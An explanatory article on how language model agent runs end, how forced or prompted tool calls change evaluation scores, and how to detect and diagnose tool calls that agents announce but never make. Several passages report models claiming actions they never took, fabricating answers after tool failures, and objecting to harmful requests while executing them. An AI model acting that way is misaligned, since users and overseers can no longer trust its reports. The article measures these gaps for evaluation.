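# Whether language model agents keep using tools unprompted, and what forced tool calls do to an evaluation

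## How an agent's run continues and ends

A language model agent is a program that works on a task by letting a large language model use tools, such as a file reader, a command line or a web browser. The model only takes in and produces text. Educated Guesswork's programming tutorial *Let's build a tool-using agent* builds a small agent from scratch and shows that ordinary code around the model does everything that affects the world. The model produces a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and its arguments, and the surrounding code recognises it and runs the tool. Developers call this code the harness. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines the harness more fully as code that also determines what the model sees, how to recover from failures, and when execution may stop.

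An agent evaluation scores a model's work on a set of tasks. The length of each run depends partly on the model, which may stop calling tools at any point, and partly on the harness, which may end the run there or make the model continue. Two equally skilled models can get different scores because one stops early, and a harness that never lets a model stop will hide this difference in when they stop.

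### The loop

The harness begins by assembling a request that contains the task, usually some standing instructions, and a description of each tool: its name, its purpose in plain language, the arguments it takes. The model responds with text, with one or more tool calls, or with both. If there is a call, the harness executes it, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back, because the model keeps no memory between requests. One model response together with the results of any tool calls in it makes up a step. (Usage varies here. Anthropic, in the documentation of its Agent SDK, calls a step a "turn", while Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, uses "turn" for everything between a message that starts work and the moment the harness hands control back.)

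An agent repeats steps until something ends the run. *Custom Agents*, a page in the documentation for the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation framework Inspect, shows a minimal version of this loop, which ends through a single branch in the code. If the response contains tool calls, the code executes them; otherwise, it exits the loop.

In a short coding task, for example, a developer tells an agent that the function `parse_date` wrongly rejects 29 February in leap years, and asks it to fix the function and make sure the tests pass. The agent has three tools, for running a command, reading a file and editing a file.

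1. The model calls the command tool to run the tests. The harness runs them and returns the output, which shows one failure.
2. The model calls the file reader on `dates.py`, and the harness returns the contents.
3. The model calls the editing tool to rewrite the leap-year check, and the harness saves the file. The new code uses a helper function that the file never imports, so it will crash when it runs. Nothing in the editing tool's result shows this.
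4. The model writes "I will now run the tests." The response ends there, with no tool call.

In a similar task in Anthropic's documentation, the model edits the file, reruns the tests, which pass, and ends with a text-only message reporting the fix. The minimal loop treats that message the same way as "I will now run the tests", because both are text without a tool call.

### What a reply without a tool call can mean

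A model may reply without a tool call because the task is finished, and the minimal loop treats every such reply that way. But the model may also need something from the user. Educated Guesswork's agent had a thermometer tool that required a room name, and the prompt did not mention a room. On some attempts the model made up "living room" and called the tool; on others it stopped and asked which room. In a chat the user can answer and the work continues, but in an unattended evaluation nobody answers, so the run ends with the question.

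A reply without a tool call can also be a refusal. Every response includes a stop reason, and Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists the value `refusal` for requests that the safety classifiers declined. But if the model declines in its own prose, the stop reason can still be `end_turn`, which is also the value for a completed answer.

An agent can also make a premature stop, which means it ends the run although the task is unfinished and it could still take useful actions. In another of the tutorial's examples, the agent read the temperature, then wrote that it could not control physical devices and offered general advice on thermostats, although it had a tool for turning on the heat. That model was small, but larger models stop early too. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) records a run in which qwen3.7-max, given a multi-stage research task, wrote out a hypothesis and then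 wrote "Stopping" and "Ready for your next instruction". The run ended after four steps and about 65 seconds, with the stop reason `end_turn`. The model had written no experiment code, and its score was zero.

The coding example shows a fifth possibility, an unmade call, which is a tool call that the model announces but does not make before its response ends. UK AISI's *ReAct Agent*, which documents Inspect's standard agent, describes this behavior and says it is usually an oversight. That is a plausible guess, but the transcript shows only that the announced call is missing.

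The labels on a response give some evidence of whether the agent has finished. OpenAI's programming library has a field that marks a model's message as either intermediate commentary or the final answer, and a commentary label on a message without a tool call would at least suggest that more was to come. Anthropic's `end_turn` is weaker evidence because it means only that the response came to a natural end. Anthropic documents empty responses of two or three tokens with this label, typically just after a tool result.

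Even so, most harnesses base the decision on the model's output. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) surveyed 17 widely used agent frameworks and found that 13 of them use a signal generated by the model to decide whether to continue, such as a tool call, a marker in the text or a call to a finishing tool. They chose the frameworks by hand, so the proportion may not hold for agents in general. They also read the source code of OpenHands, a coding agent, and found that a text reply without a call sets the run's status to `FINISHED`, which the code defines as having completed the task. OpenHands would therefore log our coding run as `FINISHED`, despite its broken edit and untested file. A separate detector assigns the status `STUCK` to runs that cannot proceed.

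### The same reply in three kinds of run

In a free run, the model may reply without a tool call, and nothing tells it to continue. If it writes "I will now run the tests" but doesn't call a tool, the harness ends the run. The evaluation then runs the tests on the edited file, which crashes, and the attempt fails.

In a required-call run, the harness uses a setting in the model's interface so that every response must contain a tool call. Step four therefore cannot go as it did above. The obvious choice is the command tool, which the model uses to run the tests, which crash because of a missing import. It adds the import at step five and gets a clean result at step six. Because the model cannot finish by writing a closing message, the harness has to offer a submit tool that the model calls to declare the task finished. Otherwise, the run will continue until it hits some limit.

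In a prompted run, the model can write its sentence and stop. The harness keeps the sentence in the conversation and adds a continuation message, a short request to carry on or submit. The model runs the tests at step five and makes the same repair as in the required-call run, but one step later.

Suppose an evaluator gives the same model this task 100 times. In 70 attempts, the model does everything right. In the other 30, without intervention, it makes the broken edit and stops after saying it will run the tests. The invented figures below show how one model can get three different scores.

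| Kind of run | What happens in the 30 attempts | Successes out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Free | The run ends with the file broken | 70 |
| Required-call | The model runs the tests and repairs the file in 24, and submits the broken file in 6 | 94 |
| Prompted | The model runs the tests and repairs the file in 27, and submits the broken file in 3 | 97 |

The results in the last two rows could just as easily be reversed. A required tool call need not be useful, and the model can satisfy the requirement by submitting immediately.

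The way a harness handles a reply without a tool call can change task success by more than 25 percentage points. Wang and colleagues ran eight models on 12 scripted two-step tasks in scheduling and customer support, six times each, and judged success by the state of the simulated environment. In one configuration, a reply without a tool call handed control back to a scripted user. The models completed 53.8% of tasks, and 45.5% of runs stalled because control had gone to a user with nothing to add. In another, the harness checked whether the task was done and, if it was not, told the model to proceed and use defaults for any missing details. Success rose to 81.1%. When the message did not give permission to use defaults, success was only 40.8%.

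The gap between 53.8% and 81.1% shows that the rule for handling a reply without a call, together with the message that goes with it, can change a success rate by tens of percentage points on unchanged tasks. The gap does not isolate the effect of prompting. The first configuration is not quite a free run, since a scripted user does reply, and the second relied on the harness knowing the true state of the task, which most harnesses do not. Wang and colleagues call it a comparison of configurations.

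### The submit tool

An agent with a submit tool ends its run by calling that tool. UK AISI gives two reasons for including one in Inspect's standard agent. First, if only `submit()` counts as finishing, the harness can treat any reply without a tool call as a mistake and encourage the model to continue. Second, an explicit submission lets an evaluation allow several attempts, with the harness scoring each answer and letting the model try again if it is wrong.

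Joshi, describing the design of his own harness, adds that a finishing tool lets the harness make a last check before the run ends, such as looking for a job still running in the background. Ending on plain text is simple but leaves no chance for this check. A finishing tool can also introduce bugs, because the model may write a remark alongside the finishing call, and a harness that treats the remark as the closing message can stop the work early.

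A submit tool does not by itself make a run forced. According to GitHub's *The agent loop*, the model in the command-line version of the coding assistant Copilot can call `task_complete` to declare its work done. In interactive mode it doesn't have to, and the loop ends when the model stops calling tools, so this is a free run. In autopilot mode, if the model stops without calling `task_complete`, the program sends it a message saying that it has not finished, which makes this a prompted run. Inspect's standard agent also does prompted runs by default. With `submit=False`, the agent ends when the model stops calling tools, unless the evaluator supplies a different rule.

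Calling the submit tool also doesn't mean the task is finished. In one run that Wang and colleagues reproduce, a GPT model had to restore a customer's mobile data speed to at least 200 Mbps, but it called `done()` when the measured speed was 27.5 Mbps, and the run stopped. A submit tool therefore solves the problem of a missing tool call, but the model can still stop too early. The sensible precaution is to score the work regardless of what the agent declares. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026) does this in its tests of models that control robots, where the evaluator checks the final output or the state of the environment.

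### Limits and errors

Many runs end without the model choosing to stop. "Token limit" can mean three things (tokens are the short pieces of text that models read and write). The first is a cap on a single response, which can cut the model off partway through a tool call. A carelessly kept log will then show the call as missing rather than truncated. Anthropic marks this case with the stop reason `max_tokens`. The second is the context window, the most text that a model can take in at once. When it fills up, Inspect's standard agent ends the run by default. The third is a token budget that an evaluator can set for the whole run.

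Step limits vary widely. In the programs that Wang and colleagues examined, the default is 10 rounds of tool use in Home Assistant, a home automation system, 20 steps in Vercel's AI SDK and 500 in OpenHands. When the limit is low, it also matters what counts as a step. Anthropic's limit includes the closing text-only reply, and a limit of two on its four-step example would have stopped the run before the model edited anything. For time limits, Inspect distinguishes clock time from working time, which excludes waits for a busy provider or another shared resource. A spending cap or a person pressing a stop button can also end a run.

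The remaining way for a run to end is an error, such as a dropped connection or a crash in the harness. An error isn't evidence about the model's willingness to continue, but it can end up in the data as if it were. Joshi warns that some harnesses handle an error locally and store the run as "completed", and he found that his own had stored a reply as whole when the connection had closed without any stop reason. His rule is that every run should end with exactly one recorded reason. It's hard to study stopping without this record, because a step count alone doesn't distinguish a run that hit its step limit while the model was still working from one that ended at the same step with a text reply.

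### Two questions about one model

An evaluator may want to know what a model can do if something keeps it working. For example, if a model fails at a dangerous task but would have succeeded after one more message, its failure does not show that it is safe. Required-call and prompted runs suit this purpose, but they risk over-continuation, in which the model keeps making tool calls after the task is done or after the evidence shows that more calls will not help.

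The other question is how long and how reliably the model continues useful tool use in a free run, when nobody keeps it working. This is its unprompted persistence. In the invented example above, a developer who read "97%" and then put the model into a free loop would see it fail three times in ten. The forced score doesn't reflect these failures because the harness repaired most of the stops before scoring. The free score of 70%, in turn, doesn't show that one more message would have turned nearly all the failures into successes.

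Which question matters depends on where the model will run, and that is not always decided in advance. A developer using Copilot's command line can switch the same model from interactive mode, where the loop ends when the model stops calling tools, to autopilot, where the loop continues.

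## Detecting tool calls that are announced but never made

The free run of the leap-year task ended with "I will now run the tests" and no call. In a log that records only calls, that ending looks the same as a finished answer, so counting calls that were announced but never made requires comparing what the model wrote with what it called. A person can do this for a few dozen transcripts, but for thousands, evaluators usually use a second language model, called a judge, and then have to find out how often it is wrong.

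### Marking, matching and classifying

The first step is to divide the transcript into turns. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a study of assistants that promise things they cannot do, defines a turn as everything the agent does between a user message and handing control back, so one turn may contain many steps. In a prompted run, the turn should end where the continuation message begins. If the model says it will run the tests but stops, and runs them only after that message, the call was still unmade when the turn ended. A coder who searches the whole run for a matching call will miss every case where the model made the call only after the harness prompted it to continue.

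The next step is to mark each explicit statement that the model is about to use a tool, such as "Let me check the logs." Tang and colleagues have a useful list of what to leave out: offers, statements of ability, suggestions to the user, closing pleasantries, and promises that wait for the user's next message. Text that the model drafts for someone else doesn't count either, even if the draft promises a phone call. They also leave out plans that the model narrates during the turn, because they study promises about what happens after it, but those plans are the ones to keep when looking for unmade calls. It is best to mark the statements before looking at the calls, since a coder who knows that a call is missing may read a vague remark as a promise.

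The next step is to look for each announced call in the same turn and compare arguments only as far as the model stated them. "I'll read `dates.py`" names a file, while "I'll run the tests" doesn't specify the command. Requiring an exact match produces many false mismatches. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gave agents small tasks with files, calendars and messages, and checked whether their calls carried out the action each scenario intended. A rule that required every argument to match accepted 600 of 1,011 calls. Two people who reviewed a sample estimated that 94% and 96% of calls did what was intended, and most of the rejected calls differed only in formatting.

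The last step is to classify the result. *When Agents Look the Same* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses five labels, which the table applies to the leap-year task.

| Label | When it applies | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | The model makes the call it announced, or announces nothing and calls nothing | "I'll run the tests", then the test command |
| Wrong tool | The model announces one tool and calls another | "I'll run the tests", then the submit tool |
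| Wrong parameters | The tool is right, but its arguments differ from the announced ones | "I'll read `dates.py`", then a call that reads `utils.py` |
| Omission | The model announces a call and never makes it in that turn | "I will now run the tests", then nothing |
| Action without declared intent | The model makes a call that neither its text nor the earlier conversation explains | A call that deletes a file nobody mentioned |

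An omission is an unmade call, though the label does not show why the call is missing.

Yang and colleagues include a rule for models that write several passages of reasoning before they act. If a model declares a call in one passage, continues reasoning in the next and then makes the call, the judge must treat the sequence as normal. The judge can record an omission only if the declared call never runs in that turn. For example, a model might write "I'll run the tests", reconsider an import, read `dates.py` and only then run the tests. A judge that checked only the next action would record a failure, which would make models that reason at length seem less reliable than models that act at once.

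A model may withdraw an announcement for a good reason ("I'll run the tests. Actually, you asked me not to"), and without a separate label for this, sensible changes of mind will count as failures. The definitions of "wrong tool" and "omission" can also overlap. If the model announces the tests, reads a file instead and stops, both fit, so the coder needs a rule for choosing between them. This rule matters most in required-call runs, where the model may write "I will now run the tests" and then call the submit tool. The tests go unrun, as in the free run, but the label changes from omission to wrong tool.

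### How often it happens

Yang and colleagues built their scheme to find models that behave alike, perhaps because one learned from another's output. They ran 18 models from eight providers on 50 customer-service tasks in each of three settings (airline, retail and telecom), and used a judge to compare each model with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The judge assigns the five labels, then scores from 1 to 5 how similar the two models' patterns are. Yang and colleagues don't report omission rates by model, and readers can't work them out from the similarity scores, because two models get a high score whether both omit calls or neither does.

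Tang and colleagues come closer to measuring how often models announce a tool call without making it. They wrote or collected 293 requests such as "Remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning" and gave them to four open-weight models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. In one setup, the models had a scheduling tool and had to call it in the same turn for a promised reminder to be set. At first count, 16.4% of the promises that needed a call lacked one, but more than half of these came in replies that asked the user for a missing detail, such as the time of the reminder. Excluding those replies, the rate was 7.6%, ranging from zero for Gemma 4 12B to 9.6% for Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger model, left 1.2% of its promises without a call, although it also served as the judge. These promises were about actions to be taken after the turn, whereas a tool call that is announced but never made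 was due during the turn. The rates are still some evidence that models can promise an action, have the right tool and fail to use it, but they are not an estimate for coding agents.

Studies of agent failure count broader categories than tool calls that are announced but never made. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) lists 14 failure modes, including "reasoning-action mismatch" and "premature termination". *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applies this list to its own agents' trajectories and reports 13.2% for mismatch and 6.2% for premature termination. The top-level categories add up to 100%, so these are percentages of the failures found, not of runs.

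Second-hand accounts of Cemri and colleagues' work differ, so it would be risky to quote these percentages as their own. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a study of more than 200 traces, while *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) describes a dataset of more than 1,600. *Silent Failure* puts 36.94% of failures in the category that contains mismatches, while *Think Locally, Explain Globally* puts 32.3% there. The accounts may draw on successive versions of the data.

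The categories also fit unmade calls poorly. A mismatch includes any action that contradicts the model's reasoning, such as calling the wrong tool, and *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) defines its own "action mismatch" as selecting such an action. A model that announces a call and stops has selected no action, so a coder might well label the case premature termination.

### Other gaps between words and actions

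A model can claim to have made a call when it made none. Tang and colleagues found this most often when the assistant had a memory tool, which it failed to call in 10.4% of responses despite telling the user that it had saved a preference. Such a claim is harder to notice than an announced call that never follows, because "All tests pass" can be mistaken for a finished answer, while "I will now run the tests" shows that the tests have not run yet. The coder should therefore mark claims about completed actions separately and check each one against the log.

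Checking that the agent made a call is not enough, because the call may have failed. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reports that when tools returned errors or partial data, 6–26% of runs ended in a confident answer that the agent had made up.

Soni (2026), in *ToolFailBench*, separates failures before a call from failures after it. Soni tested 19 models on 750 questions that required a tool and 250 that did not, in fields such as finance and medicine. For the tool questions, the tool returned a value that contradicted what a model would probably remember, so the answer showed whether the model had used the result. Each failed answer to a tool question got one of these labels:

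- Tool-Skip: the model made no valid call.
- Result-Ignore: the model called the tool but did not use what it returned.
- Output-Fabrication: the model called the tool and added invented details that the result did not contain.

Skipping was the most common failure for every model except Llama-3.1-8B. Skipping rates ranged from 11.80% for Grok-4.3 to 28.53% for Qwen2.5-7B, and fabrication never exceeded 2.42%. Llama-3.1-8B had a lower skipping rate than Qwen2.5-7B, at 20.64%, but it ignored the tool's result in 30.43% of cases, compared with 5.11% for Qwen. Counting only missing calls would therefore have made Llama look better at using tools than Qwen.

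Soni's label for skipped calls does not require the model to have announced a call, so the model may simply have answered from memory. Similarly, in *ToolTurns* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini handled 28.3% of users' opening requests without calling any of the service's tools, but it had not necessarily announced a call in those cases. Soni also describes two smaller models that made no valid calls yet sometimes wrote answers as if they were citing a tool. Those answers belong with the false claims, although for one of the models the software that reads its calls may have been partly at fault.

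A model's answer to a hypothetical question also doesn't count as an announcement. Pochampally showed ten models a proposed action, such as permanently deleting a file, and asked whether they would act, ask permission, request a missing fact or refuse. The models then received 48 of the same scenarios as tasks, with simulated tools and a way to ask the user. All ten asked less often during the tasks than in their judgments. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, for example, chose to ask permission in 47.5% of its judgments but ended only 4.2% of its task episodes with a question.

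A model in an acting episode had not said that it would ask, so this drop should not be counted as broken promises. Unlike the judgment question, the tasks did not show the proposed action or mention permission, and the response format also differed. Pochampally does not identify which difference caused the drop. One model's rate of choosing to act changed by 52.5 percentage points even between equivalent wordings of the judgment question. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model will make its calls should therefore look at transcripts of it working, not its answers about what it would do.

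A model can also do the reverse, objecting to an action in its text while making the tool call that carries it out. In *Lumen-bench*, Bonás, Laitz and colleagues (2026) gave 30 models harmful workplace requests in five languages, with tools that could carry them out in simulation. In one case Qwen3-14B objected that a bribe was illegal while attempting to pay it. Among sessions where the model made a call with meaningful arguments, the judge found a refusal or ethical objection alongside a harmful call in 8.57%. A coder who read only the text of these sessions would record refusals, but when Bonás and colleagues replayed the sessions in a simulated organization, 69.26% of them changed its records, files or settings.

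### What user reports can show

A user of a coding product may post a transcript in which the assistant says "Now I'll update the config file" and stops. A complete transcript shows that the behavior occurs outside laboratory tests. Researchers can also try to reproduce the case, particularly if the user gives the model, the product version and the full log. A screenshot is weaker evidence, since the product may have made a call that its interface did not display.

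User reports cannot show how often models announce a tool call without making it, because people post about failures and rarely about calls that went through. A burst of complaints may reflect a worse model, a faulty harness update or just more users.

Even complete logs show the behavior only in situations that users create. Tang and colleagues searched two public collections of chatbot conversations for requests to act later, and none of the candidates passed their review. They found that empty promises were rare in chat logs from 2023 and 2024, and attributed this to few users asking for later action. A low rate in those logs is therefore weak evidence about an assistant that people use for reminders.

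### Checking a judge against human labels

To check a judge, two people should independently label the same transcripts, following a written protocol and without seeing the judge's output. The sample must include turns that the judge did not flag, because flagged turns can reveal only false alarms, not missed cases. Tang and colleagues had two annotators label 300 responses, and both read 100 of them. They drew half the sample from responses where their software had found a promise or a false claim, and half from the rest.

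The first thing to establish is whether the people agree with each other. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of items on which they agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Tang and colleagues' annotators reached 0.94. Pochampally's reviewers agreed on 97.0% of calls, but their kappa was only 0.687. Nearly all the calls were acceptable, so chance alone would have produced agreement on about 90%. Unmade calls are also likely to be rare, and a judge that never flags anything can agree with people almost all the time.

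Precision and recall measure how well the judge agrees with human annotators. Precision is the share of the judge's flags that the annotators confirm, and recall is the share of the cases the annotators found that the judge also flagged. For failures of any kind, Tang and colleagues' judge had a recall of 0.92 and a precision of 0.69. It often flagged a reply as an empty promise where the annotators saw a refusal or a question. Tang and colleagues' headline result is that the four smaller models failed in 45.9% of responses when they had no tools. After discounting the false alarms and adding nothing for missed cases, they put the rate at no less than 31.5%.

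A fuller correction uses both kinds of error. If the judge flags a share f of announcements, people confirm a share p of those flags, and people find unmade calls in a share m of the announcements it did not flag, the corrected rate is

f × p + (1 − f) × m.

If the judge flags 10% of announcements, people confirm 70% of the flags, and 2% of the unflagged announcements are also unmade calls, the corrected rate is 7% + 1.8% = 8.8%. Missed cases can outnumber confirmed flags when the unflagged group is large. In *Lumen-bench*, people confirmed only two thirds of the judge's objection-with-call labels, yet correction raised the estimate from 8.57% to 12.89%. This is probably because the judge had given the plain-compliance label to ten times as many cases, so even a modest share of misses among them added many cases. The interval for the corrected estimate is 4.89% to 24.08%. The correction is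 based on 83 Portuguese cases that one author labelled, and it assumes that the judge makes the same errors in the other four languages.

Two judges can agree and both be wrong, so their labels still need checking against human ones. Soni combined a fixed rule with two judge models, and the three agreed fairly well (a three-rater kappa of 0.693), but Soni warns that the judges may share blind spots. Yang and colleagues compared two judge models' similarity scores, given on a scale of 1 to 5, and the scores matched exactly in 46% of cases. They did not check their scheme's five labels against human labels, so anyone who uses the scheme to count omissions will need to do that first.

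### Per announcement, per step or per run

An evaluator needs a denominator to turn a count of unmade calls into a rate. In a hypothetical example, two models each complete 50 free runs, with 1,000 steps in total per model. Model A announces most of what it does, while Model B usually calls tools without comment. No run contains more than one unmade call.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Announcements | 200 | 20 |
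| Unmade calls | 10 | 4 |
| Rate per announcement | 5% | 20% |
| Rate per step | 1% | 0.4% |
| Rate per run | 20% | 8% |

Model B is four times as likely as Model A to leave an announced call unmade, but a developer running both would see the problem more often with Model A. The rate per announcement shows how likely a model is to make a call it has announced. The rate per run shows how many tasks the behavior affects, which matters more when deciding whether to add a continuation message. The rate per step helps estimate how many cases a large log will contain, but it falls when a model takes many routine steps, even if its announcements are no more reliable.

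The share of runs with an unmade call also depends on run length. If each announced call had an independent 5% chance of never being made, a run with four announcements would have about a 19% chance of containing at least one unmade call, and a run with 20 would have about a 64% chance. A benchmark of short tasks can therefore understate the problem for a model that will later work for hours.

*Lumen-bench* shows how much a rate can depend on its denominator. Llama-4-Scout objected while making a harmful call in 137 sessions, which is 50.37% of its sessions with a meaningful call and 59.31% of those in which it took a harmful action. Across all 30 models, the rate falls from 8.57% to about 0.7% if the denominator is every completed session, because most sessions contained no meaningful call. Reporting the counts beside the rate lets readers make these conversions.

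If a model never announces a tool call, an evaluator should leave its rate of unmade calls undefined, because there are no announcements to divide by. A rate of zero would suggest that the model makes every call it announces. Bonás and colleagues also left the rates undefined for three models in *Lumen-bench* that never made a call with meaningful arguments.

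## Finding out why a tool call is missing

Labelling a call as unmade doesn't explain why it is missing. When the leap-year run ends with "I will now run the tests" and no call, the model may have written a call that the harness failed to recognise, a length limit may have cut the response off, or the model may have ended its turn. It makes sense to start with the logs, because an evaluator can check them for software faults in minutes. Finding out why a model ended its turn takes repeated runs, and looking inside the model requires its weights.

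### Faults in the software

The serving layer is the program that runs the model and answers the harness's requests. It writes the tool descriptions into the prompt, using a template that comes with the model, and a parser then searches the model's text for a call. Each model family marks its calls differently. Red Hat, a company that sells software for running models, warns that a parser built for one family's tags can miss another family's calls, and that a parser designed to read one call per response may drop the rest.

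An investigation should therefore start with the model's raw output, before any parser has processed it. *AgentRobustBench* (2026), which tests how well agents cope with disturbances such as tools that time out, classifies failures this way, with one label for empty output and another for text in which none of its parsers finds a call. Someone should still read a sample of the second group, because it would also include calls in an unfamiliar format. Soni kept mistral-7b off the *ToolFailBench* leaderboard because of a similar doubt about its parser.

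Some responses end before the tool call because of a fault, and without careful logging it looks as if the model gave up. *The Benchmark Gap*, by Fireworks AI, a company that hosts open-weight models, reports that Kimi K2.5 occasionally produced its end-of-text token while it was still reasoning about a tool. The response then contained some reasoning but no call, and its stop reason was "stop" or "length". Fireworks fixed this by banning the token during reasoning, as the model developer's own service already did. On launch day, an overloaded gateway also returned empty responses marked as successful, so users' programs did not retry.

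A tool call can also be missing because the serving program rejected the request before the model ran. Tang and Zheng (2026), in *Measuring the Serving Stack Instead of the Model*, ran small models in a coding agent through Ollama, a program for running models locally. Ollama checks a setting in each model's template before it passes on a request with tools, and it rejected every such request for Phi-3 and Gemma-3. The harness retried, then saved a generic error message as if the model had written it. Anyone counting calls in those transcripts would report a rate of 0% for both models, although neither had run. Among other serving programs, llama.cpp ran both models, vLLM refused the same kind of request under its default settings, and SGLang accepted it but returned the call as ordinary text.

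The evaluator should also read the exact prompt that reached the model, to check that it lists the tool and explains how to call it. When Tang and Zheng added a plain list of tools and an explicit call format, the share of turns with a valid call rose from 23% to 82% for the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder, and from 59% to 89% for the 7-billion one. These figures are rough because they average eight runs per model. The method of averaging also matters. In one setup, the smallest Qwen model's share was 34% when each run counted equally but 85% when all turns were pooled, because one run repeated valid calls for 41 turns.

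vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* traces a larger failure step by step. On a set of 4,000 requests, Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, made 1,286 valid tool calls on Moonshot's own service and 218 on vLLM. Most of the gap came from one fault: vLLM left out the marker that tells the model its turn has begun, so the model continued the conversation as plain text. The engineer who investigated found this by building the prompt by hand and sending it to the model directly, which removed most of the failures. vLLM was also turning empty messages in the conversation history into stray code in the prompt, and its parser was discarding calls whose identifiers were in a slightly wrong format. After the fixes, the number of valid calls rose to about 1,000.

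Reading the raw output would have revealed the parser fault, because the discarded calls were in the text, but not the missing marker. Without the marker, the model often wrote no call at all, so its output looked like that of a model that tends not to use tools.

### Comparing hosts

Moonshot built a test for such faults, the K2 Vendor Verifier. According to Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025), Kimi K2 performed inconsistently across hosts and customers had no easy way to check. The verifier sends a fixed set of conversations to a host and records, for each one, whether the model calls a tool. It then compares these decisions with the ones the model made on Moonshot's service. Its main score, as EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* explains in the documentation for a version of the test, is

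F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Here P and R are precision and recall, calculated as when checking a judge, but with the official service's decisions replacing the human labels. EvalScope's rough pass mark is 0.73.

After the fixes, vLLM scored 0.836. The model attempted 1,325 calls on vLLM, close to the official 1,286, but recall was only 0.852, so about 15% of the conversations with an official call had none on vLLM. Comparing only the totals would have hidden this. Some disagreement is normal because model output is partly random, and even two runs on the same host will differ.

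The verifier's standard is Moonshot's own commercial service, so a high score means that a host reproduces the official behavior, which need not be the right behavior. Sampling settings, which control how random the output is, are also worth comparing. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, which introduces a broader successor to the verifier, says that wrong settings caused a significant portion of the odd benchmark scores users reported. The new verifier checks these settings before it runs anything else.

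Fixing the host doesn't always restore missing tool calls. Fireworks still saw unstable output from Kimi K2.5 when it combined reasoning with tools, and believes the model is the cause.

### Whether the model needed the tool

A model may skip a tool because it can answer without one. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) decided whether a tool was necessary separately for each model, because a small model may need a calculator for a sum that a larger one can do unaided. They asked the model each question ten times without tools, and counted the tool as unnecessary only if all ten answers were correct. They then gave the model a calculator or a search tool and recorded whether it made a call.

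Cheng and colleagues tested two Qwen3 and two Llama models on 4,000 arithmetic problems, ranging from "21 + 59" to long chains of operations, and on the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, which tests factual reliability. The models' tool use did not match their need for the tool on 26.5–54.0% of the arithmetic problems and 30.8–41.8% of the TruthfulQA questions. These totals combine missing calls with unnecessary ones, which the table separates. Its last column, calculated from their reported counts, gives the share of needed calls that were missing.

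| Model | Questions | Needed, not called | Not needed, called | Total mismatch | Needed calls missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Arithmetic | 3.5% | 38.2% | 41.7% | 24% |
| Qwen3-4B | Arithmetic | 14.5% | 12.0% | 26.5% | 70% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Arithmetic | 30.1% | 8.4% | 38.5% | 74% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Arithmetic | 39.0% | 15.0% | 54.0% | 75% |
| Qwen3-8B | TruthfulQA | 17.9% | 13.2% | 31.1% | 68% |
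| Qwen3-4B | TruthfulQA | 18.7% | 23.1% | 41.8% | 60% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | TruthfulQA | 15.9% | 14.9% | 30.8% | 57% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | TruthfulQA | 20.1% | 12.7% | 32.8% | 74% |

On arithmetic, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B have similar totals but nearly opposite faults. Qwen3-8B mostly called the calculator when it did not need to, while Llama-3.1-8B skipped it on three quarters of the problems where it needed it. A model's habits can also change with the subject. Qwen3-8B missed 24% of needed calls on arithmetic but 68% on TruthfulQA.

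A missing call in this table does not always mean a wrong answer, because the definition of need is strict. A model that answers correctly nine times out of ten counts as needing the tool, although skipping it would usually do no harm. Increasing the number of attempts from 5 to 15 raised the average share of arithmetic problems that needed a tool from 26.2% to 34.7%. A model can also count as needing a tool that would not have helped. Whether search helps is doubtful for some TruthfulQA questions, because it can return the same popular misconceptions that the questions are designed to test for.

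### Reading the decision from inside the model

As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers for every token, called a hidden state. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict some property from these numbers. It computes

p = σ(w · h + b),

where h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b until p is high for examples that have the property and low for the rest. The weights define a direction in the space of hidden states, and the further a hidden state lies along it, the more confident the probe is.

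Cheng and colleagues trained one set of probes to predict whether the model needed the tool and another to predict whether the model would call it. They tested both on held-out questions, using the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for chance-level prediction and 1 for perfect prediction. The call probes scored above 0.4 in most layers of nearly every model. The need probes often scored above 0.4 on arithmetic, but much less often on TruthfulQA.

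They then compared the directions of the two probes using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The directions overlapped somewhat in the middle layers, particularly in the Qwen models on arithmetic. They were nearly perpendicular in the late layers at the last token of the prompt, where the model selects its first output word. Llama-3.1-70B, a much larger model, showed the same pattern, with similarities of −0.018 on arithmetic and 0.026 on TruthfulQA at the final layer.

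Finally, Cheng and colleagues traced where each mismatch arose, using the need probe's output as a stand-in for what the model recognised. They counted a mismatch as a failure of recognition if the probe was wrong about the need, and as a failure between recognition and action if the probe was right but the model acted otherwise. Most mismatches in Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B were the second kind, and many occurred when the probe was highly confident. Cheng and colleagues call this a "knowing-doing gap".

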